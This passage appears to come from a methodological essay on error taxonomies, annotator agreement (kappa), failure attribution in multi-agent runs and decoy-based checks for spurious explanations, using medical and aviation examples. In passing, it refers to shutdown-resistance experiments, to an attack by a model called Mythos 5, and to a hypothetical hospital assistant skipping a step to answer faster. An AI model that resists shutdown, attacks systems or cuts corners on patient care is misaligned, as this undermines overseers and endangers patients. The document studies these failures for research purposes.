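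The distinction between weak and strong recommendations applies to AI systems too. An instruction to be careful about allergies works only if the assistant follows it, much as training works only if staff apply it. Software that blocks a penicillin prescription for an allergic patient works even when the assistant ignores the instruction.

### A taxonomy of errors in medical calculations

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) combined classification and elimination in *From Scores to Steps*, a study of language models' errors in medical calculations. They classified the errors from the models' written answers, as a hospital team classifies causes from the record. They then gave the models tools that targeted particular errors and counted the errors again.

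They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions about patients that require standard formulas, such as one for estimating kidney function. They removed 108 faulty questions, which left 940. The original scoring accepted most answers within 5% of the correct value. In one case, a model used the wrong formula to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar. The original scoring accepted its answer of 135.4, although the correct value was 137.2.

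Wang and colleagues had another language model check each answer in four steps: the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final result. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all four. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% under the original scoring to 43.6% under this one. For each wrong answer, they recorded only the first step that failed, so an answer with a wrong formula and bad arithmetic counted only as a formula failure.

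They also sorted the errors into eight types and allowed several types per answer:

- a wrong or distorted formula
- a wrong value taken from the notes
- a misunderstanding of what a finding means clinically
- a missing value
- a missing adjustment for a characteristic such as sex or age
- a failure to convert units
- an arithmetic error
- a rounding error

The first tool looked up the relevant formula and put it in the prompt. It worked much like a knowledge oracle, since the correct formula was always among the first two results when the researchers tested the search. The second tool had the model write a short program, which a computer then ran to do the arithmetic. The table shows how many errors of each of five types Llama 3.1 8B made.

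| Error type | Neither tool | Formula only | Program only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Missing value | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Wrong value from the notes | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Clinical misunderstanding | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Each tool greatly reduced the errors it targeted, which supports the labels, but the tools also affected other types of error. Supplying the formula removed 108 arithmetic errors and more than half of the missing-value errors, probably because the formula shows which values the model needs. Having the model write a program added 122 missing-value errors and 115 wrong-value errors. An investigator could not have predicted these side effects from the label counts alone.

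Another of the experiments allows a direct comparison between classifying errors and removing them. With the program but no formula lookup, the system answered 25.6% of the questions correctly, and the formula was the first mistake in 72% of its failures. Formula failures therefore affected about 54% of all questions:

(1 − 0.256) × 0.72 ≈ 0.54

If the lookup had corrected every one of these and the later steps had succeeded, accuracy would have risen by 54 points, but it rose by 39, to 64.7%. The formula was still the first mistake in about 7% of all questions, and in roughly another 7% the system got the formula right but failed at a later step. The label correctly identified the biggest problem, but using it to predict the gain from fixing that problem would have given a figure more than a third too high.

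The taxonomy is more specific than the Eindhoven model because the researchers knew the correct formula and values for every question. It has no category for organizational causes, such as a hospital's decision to use the model without a calculator, or for a model's goals. If the hospital assistant left the patient's weight out of a dose calculation, the label would be "missing value" whether the weight was no longer in its context or the assistant had skipped the step to answer sooner.

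## How well annotators agree about causes

A label such as "missing value" is useful only if different annotators, whether people or models, would give it to the same error. The usual measure is kappa, which compares how often two annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators read 100 harmful answers from the hospital assistant and decide whether each came from a misgeneralized goal. Each of them says yes to 10 answers:

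| | Second annotator says yes | Second annotator says no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator says yes | 3 | 7 |
| First annotator says no | 7 | 83 |

The two annotators agree on 86 of the 100 answers. If each had said yes to 10 answers chosen at random, both would have said no to about 81 and yes to about 1, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. This low figure is fair, because they agreed on only 3 of the 17 answers in which at least one of them suspected a bad goal. If each had said yes to half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

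Agreement also depends on what the annotators had to decide. Two people can easily agree that a patient received the wrong drug but disagree about how many causes the error had or what they were.

### Agreement in hospitals

Bowditch and colleagues' Australian study of incident investigations measured agreement on the easiest of these decisions. Two researchers practised together on 20 reports, then separately classified 40 others. Kappa was 0.95 for the type of incident, such as a fall or a medication error, and 0.82 for a finer category of what went wrong.

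Their main result has no agreement figure, because five researchers divided the 300 reports among themselves and only one of them coded the contributing factors in each report. They kept a shared codebook and met every week to settle unclear cases, which should have made the coding more uniform. But they could not learn from these meetings how often two researchers would have coded the same factor differently without either of them finding it unclear. They had to clarify, for example, the distinction between an organization's policies and local protocols. The two belonged to different levels of the health system in their framework, so the decision affected the share of causes at each level.

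In their study of Dutch emergency departments, Smits and colleagues cite an earlier test in which their group used the same method on reports from several kinds of hospital department. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.70 when they sorted root causes into the five main groups, 0.63 when they used all 20 categories, and only 0.45 on the number of root causes in an event.

In the Dutch study, 50% of events had one root cause, 39% had two, 10% had three and 1% had four. If the annotators in the earlier test assigned one to four causes in the same proportions, chance agreement was about 41%, and a kappa of 0.45 means that they agreed on the number in roughly two thirds of events. The published shares count every root cause once, so an annotator who divides one nurse's mistake into two causes raises the human share, even if everyone would call both causes human. A single researcher analysed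 all 522 events, so the 60% share for human causes partly reflects how that person divided events into causes.

Small disagreements also add up when an incident needs several labels. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* reports on 430 surgical deaths that reviewers checked for non-technical errors, such as poor communication or leadership. Kappa was 0.89 for whether any such error had occurred and between 0.79 and 0.92 for each of four kinds of error. For all four kinds together, it fell to 0.69. The numbers are a better guide than the verbal labels, because this study calls 0.69 "moderate" agreement while Smits and colleagues call 0.63 "substantial".

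### Agreement about aviation accidents

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which began in US military aviation, has 19 categories ranging from pilot errors to organizational influences. Researchers seem to have tested its reliability more often than that of most similar systems, according to *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*.

Most of the results are favourable. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014 and found that most reported acceptable agreement. The review was not independent, because Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS. Both also took part in a large test by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, which used 125 safety professionals recruited from training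 workshops. Ergai and colleagues concluded that the system is reliable, although training and the number of factors to classify affect the results.

However, the participants had an easier task than an accident investigator. Ergai and colleagues gave them 95 causal factors from real cases, five for each category, so the participants didn't have to decide what the causes were or how many there were. The Dutch annotators agreed least on those decisions.

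A task closer to an investigation produced a more ambiguous result. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips asked 22 military officers to classify information from an interview with someone involved in an aviation incident. The average kappa was 0.75, but the officers agreed strongly about the factors that had not contributed. Most factors on a long list are irrelevant to any one incident and easy for trained officers to rule out, so the average across the list can be high even if the officers disagree about the few factors that mattered.

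*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports the least favourable result, which comes from ordinary working conditions. Air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded incidents from military air traffic control, and both groups showed low consensus about the categories. Expertise in human factors was therefore not enough to produce agreement, and an organization that adopts HFACS should test it on its own staff and incidents before relying on the published figures.

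### Labels for language-model errors

Annotators of model errors have particular trouble separating missing knowledge from bad reasoning. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) sorted 34,532 wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to medical exam questions into three categories. "Knowledge deficit" meant that the answer contained false medical facts, and "reasoning chain break" meant that the facts were mostly right but the logic connecting them failed. "Overthinking" meant a long wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A program found the overthinking cases by counting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between the other two labels.

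To check the labels, two fourth-year medical students, whom the paper calls experts, separately labelled 500 of the answers. Their kappa was 0.61, and they disagreed mainly about whether an answer showed a knowledge deficit or broken reasoning. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed less well with the automated labels (kappa 0.30). It confirmed 88% of the knowledge deficits but only 44% of the reasoning breaks.

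Liu also had three Claude models label the same 100 answers. All three gave the same label in 40% of cases. The two strongest agreed in 69%, but their kappa was only 0.28, because chance would have produced agreement in about 57%. Each of these two labeled as knowledge deficits more than half of the answers that Haiku had labeled as reasoning breaks.

The models seem to disagree because they separate the causes differently. Random carelessness does not explain the disagreement well, since Haiku was fairly consistent with itself. Among questions with at least one wrong answer, 90% received a single label for all their wrong answers. Their disagreement is understandable because an answer with broken logic usually reaches a false conclusion, and an annotator then has to decide whether that falsehood started the error or resulted from it. In the hospital, that decision would determine whether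 to buy a drug database or make the assistant check its reasoning. Supplying the relevant facts and running the question again would give better evidence than a third annotator's opinion.

Liu bases the paper's main claims on overthinking, where the students' labels matched the automated ones in 94% of cases. A program can assign this label by counting reruns, which makes it easy to reproduce. The students saw only one answer to each question, however, so it is unclear how they recognized a pattern that depends on ten answers.

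Other taxonomies of model errors have reached similar levels of agreement. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, report kappas of 0.57 to 0.69 for a taxonomy of the errors models make when the same questions are presented as text or as images.

Raw percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used 17 labels to describe what went wrong when agents failed at mathematics, science and other problems. Two people and the model GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether each label applied to each of 42 failed attempts, so each annotator made 714 yes-or-no decisions.

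| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | 95% range for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 86.8% | 0.47 | 0.39–0.55 |
| The model and the people, on average | 88.0% | 0.54 | 0.47–0.60 |

Most labels do not apply to most attempts, so chance agreement was about 75%. The paper also reports a measure of overlap that counts only positive labels, which implies that when at least one person assigned a label, both did about 38% of the time.

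The model's higher kappa does not mean it is a better judge than the people. The two ranges overlap, and the model may simply share one person's standards, since it agreed with that person on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%.

Zhou and colleagues state that their labels describe observable errors, not root causes. For example, the repetition label requires at least two similar cycles of reasoning or action without new evidence or progress. The two annotators worked from written definitions like this for every label, but their agreement on what had happened was still only 0.47. They would probably agree less about why it happened.

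### Which step to blame

Some researchers try to identify the exact step at which a run went wrong. They mostly study systems where several language models have different roles, such as planning a search and carrying it out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, describe a case in which the answer had to respect a five-minute walking limit. The planning agent noted the limit at step 14, the browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. One could blame the planner for not passing on the limit clearly, or the browser for ignoring it.

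The best-known test of this skill is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Experts marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each. Wang and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their method, CHIEF, identified the right agent in about 77% of runs. It identified the right step in 52.0% of runs by automatically designed systems and 29.3% of runs by hand-designed systems.

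Low scores like these have given models a reputation for being bad at finding causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores to the benchmark instead. The researchers built their own benchmark, MP-Bench, from 289 failed runs and paid three experienced AI engineers to mark every step that helped cause each failure. The work took about 346 hours in total.

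All three engineers blamed 16.2% of the steps that any of them blamed, exactly two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed the remaining 56.1%. These figures imply that an average pair of engineers agreed on about 31% of the steps that either of them blamed, a little below the 38% for the two people in the AlphaDiana study. A kappa can't be calculated because the figures leave out the steps that nobody blamed.

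Some of the disagreement was about what a good run would have looked like. One engineer might think the agents should have searched the web first, and so blame the step where they started writing code. Another might find it acceptable to start with code and blame a later mistake in it. If a benchmark records only the first engineer's choice, it will count a model as wrong for giving the second engineer's answer.

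We can't tell how much of the shortfall on Who&When is due to the models without knowing how often a second expert would choose the same step as the benchmark. If the second expert would do so in only 60% of runs, a model that imitated this expert perfectly would score 60%, and 52% would be close to human performance. If the expert would do so in 95% of runs, 52% would be poor.

Instead, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many engineers blamed them and score how closely a model's ranking matches, with 1 as a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-designed systems and 0.79 on the automatically designed ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The models clearly have some ability to find steps that experts consider important. But this score gives credit for partial matches, so it can't be compared with the percentages on Who&When, and it doesn't prove that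 the low scores there come mainly from the labels.

Two things suggest that the Who&When labels contain real information. First, CHIEF scored higher than eight other methods, which would be unlikely if the labels were arbitrary. Second, Who&When's definition of a root cause is more precise than the instruction the MP-Bench engineers received. Part of the engineers' disagreement may come from that instruction, because In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidance on what counts as a correct strategy.

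In principle, an investigator could settle a dispute under the Who&When definition by correcting the step and running the system again. CHIEF instead uses a language model to reason about what a correction would have changed, which takes fewer resources but leaves the result a judgement. A rerun would also require someone to write the correction, and a correction that reveals the final answer could make almost any early step look decisive.

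A single label also causes problems when a failure needs two causes at once, such as a distant mention of the allergy and a hurrying assistant. If one annotator blames the distance and another blames the hurry, both are right, but a benchmark that accepts only one answer counts one of them as wrong. Two annotators who disagree this way in every case have zero agreement, even though neither has made a mistake.

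### When two teams decompose the same failure

Successive elimination replaces some of these judgements with measurements. If two teams run the same version of the model on the same text 1,000 times, with the same grader and a harm rate near 40%, their results will usually be within about 4 points of each other. But each team still has to choose the oracles, their wording, their order and the grader. Suppose two teams investigate the original allergy case independently and both find a harm rate of 40%:

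| | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the first two oracles | Drug class, then allergy | Allergy, then drug class |
| Missing knowledge | 15 points | 24 points |
| Context loss | 15 points | 6 points |
| Instruction to put safety first | 6 points | 9 points |
| Residual | 4 points | 1 point |

The second team's order and its stricter safety instruction explain all the differences. Neither team made an error, and each could reproduce its own results, but they would give the hospital different advice.

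Differences between graders have a more predictable effect. Suppose a grader wrongly flags a share f of safe answers and misses a share m of harmful ones. If the true harm rate is h, the measured rate is

measured rate = f + (1 − f − m) × h

Every drop is therefore multiplied by the same factor, 1 − f − m, so the causes keep their relative sizes. With f = 5% and m = 10%, a true drop of 15 points appears as 12.75 and one of 6 points appears as 5.1, but the residual grows from 4% to 8.4%.

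The formula fails if an oracle changes how often the grader errs. For example, a reminder of the allergy may lead the model to warn against amoxicillin more often, and a grader that searches for drug names would wrongly flag those warnings. Each team should therefore check a sample of its grader's decisions for every version of the conversation and report the kappa between the grader and a human expert.

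Independent teams have rarely broken down the same failure by cause, so nobody knows how much the share they assign to each cause would typically differ. The nearest examples are the shutdown experiments by Palisade Research and Google DeepMind, and the experiments on Mythos 5 by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In both pairs, much of the difference between the results seems to come from the wording and position of the text the researchers added.

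A direct test would be feasible. Two teams could work from the same transcript, with access to the same model, without seeing each other's oracles until both had finished. They could then exchange oracles, orders and graders one at a time and repeat the runs. If the shares became similar once both teams used the same order, for instance, the order caused the difference. Since the results are numbers, the natural measure of reliability would be the difference between the two teams' shares in percentage points. Kappa would be kept for decisions such as which cause was the largest.

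### Choosing the best of many explanations

The freedom to choose oracles also makes it easy to find one that seems to work. Suppose an investigator tries 20 useless additions to the allergy conversation, runs each 100 times and compares the results with a true harm rate of 40%. The results will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will on average appear to lower the harm rate by about 9 percentage points. If the investigator reports only that one, readers will see a plausible cause that seems to account for a sizable share of the harm.

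*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this problem with Janus, a procedure that looks for properties of questions, such as length, that go with a higher or lower error rate. The investigator first writes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and divides the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, Janus calculates the difference in error rates between discovery questions that have the property and those that don't.

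To learn how large a difference chance can produce, Janus makes decoys. It takes one of the properties and shuffles the yes and no answers among the questions at random. The decoy has as many yes answers as the real property but no connection with the errors. For any proposed threshold, Janus estimates what proportion of the selected properties are false discoveries:

estimated false proportion = (L / K) × D / R

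Here L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, D the number of decoys that reach the threshold, and R the number of real properties that reach it. For example, if there are 41 real properties and 2 of 100 decoys reach the threshold, about 0.8 real properties should reach it by chance. If 10 real properties reach it, the estimated false proportion is about 8%. Janus uses the lowest threshold that keeps this proportion at or below 10%.

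The selected properties must then pass a check on the holdout questions, which were not used to select them. The difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points, and both groups must contain enough questions.

In a test with known difficulties, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes by following links between tables. It made errors on 65% of questions with long chains of links and on 7.5% of the others. Janus confirmed six properties, but five of them described the same difficulty, long chains, in different ways. On two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, the search tool SliceLine found groups of questions with high error rates, while Janus confirmed none of the properties the researchers had chosen to test.

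This caution has a cost. Repantis and colleagues simulated how often Janus would confirm a real difference with the same numbers of questions, and how often it would report at least one false pattern if no property had any effect:

| Test | Questions | Confirms a real 5-point difference | Confirms a real 15-point difference | Reports a false pattern when none exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
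| MuSiQue | 150 | 1.0% | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 0.4% | 3.8% | 8.5% |

With so few questions, Janus would miss a 15-point difference at least nine times out of ten. The difference had to be about 36 points, or 46 for LongBench v2, for Janus to detect it in 80% of simulations. Finding no confirmed patterns on the two benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that none exist. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction for testing many explanations, selected the same properties and reported false patterns in at most 1.6% of simulations. For LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced Janus's false reports to about 4%, so the number of decoys matters.

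An investigator can apply the same precautions to oracles. They should list all the oracles before the runs begin, and can use passages of neutral text as decoys. If the best real oracle removes no more harm than the best of an equal number of neutral passages, there is little reason to report it. If it does better, the investigator should test it again in new runs and count only the drop in those runs as its share. In the example of 20 useless additions, the winner's 9 points would shrink to around zero. Testing the oracle in fresh conversations about other patients would be an even stronger check, because it may work only with one conversation's particular wording.

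Repantis and colleagues point out that passing Janus does not show that a property causes errors. Long questions, for example, may have a higher error rate because they are also about harder subjects. An oracle that passes a similar check has stronger support, because the investigator changed only the text. It remains uncertain why the change worked, such as whether it gave the model information it needed or only made it more cautious.

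### Agreement and correctness

Disagreement sets a limit on how accurate annotators can be. If each error has one correct label, two annotators who choose different labels cannot both be right, so their average accuracy is at most

(1 + observed agreement) / 2

The two strongest Claude models in Liu's comparison agreed on 69% of answers, so their average accuracy was at most about 84%. Their agreement doesn't set a lower limit on accuracy, because two annotators can give the same wrong answer every time.

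*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) treats the two questions separately. Its system, AdaMAST, reads the records of an agent's failures and writes a taxonomy for that agent. Four language models then apply the taxonomy to new records, and the system accepts it if their average kappa is at least 0.75. Otherwise, the system revises the taxonomy, for instance by merging labels that the models confuse. Merging raises agreement, but it can erase a distinction that matters. If a taxonomy had merged "knowledge deficit" with "reasoning chain break", Liu's annotators would have avoided most of their disagreements, but a developer would have learned less about what to fix.

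Cemri and colleagues say that passing this test shows that a taxonomy is "consistently applicable", not that its labels are correct. They checked correctness separately by comparing the models' labels with those of human experts. Kappa was 0.68 with the new taxonomy and 0.52 with one written by people. This is better evidence, but the experts also worked from the record and could have mistaken the cause.

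Some tests of whether cause labels are correct are too easy. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had one language model assign cause labels to thousands of errors. Another model then chose whether each error's assigned label or a different, random label fitted better. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But a random label is often obviously wrong, such as "unit conversion error" for an answer that contains no units. A harder test would pair the assigned label with its most plausible rival, such as "factual error" with "logical reasoning error".

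Annotators can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading record. Ten annotators with the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack might have agreed almost perfectly that the cause was a "false belief". Anthropic first gave that diagnosis too, but replaced it after running experiments. Using repeated runs of one model as the annotators would have helped even less. In and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model disagreed less than different models did, so agreement between runs partly reflects the model's own habits.

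To test whether a cause label is correct, an investigator has to change the supposed cause. Sun and colleagues did this after labelling the errors that models made when questions came as images. Their labels and the length of the answers suggested that the models could read the questions but skipped the reasoning. On one set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 617 characters per answer and 94% accuracy when the questions came as text, but 32 characters and 31% accuracy when they came as images. The researchers then trained the model to give its own text-based reasoning in response to images, and its accuracy on images rose to 93%.

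That result supports the diagnosis far more strongly than a kappa of 0.69 could. But accuracy still rose to 85% when the researchers trained only the part of the model that processes images, so training may have improved how well the model reads images as well as its willingness to reason.
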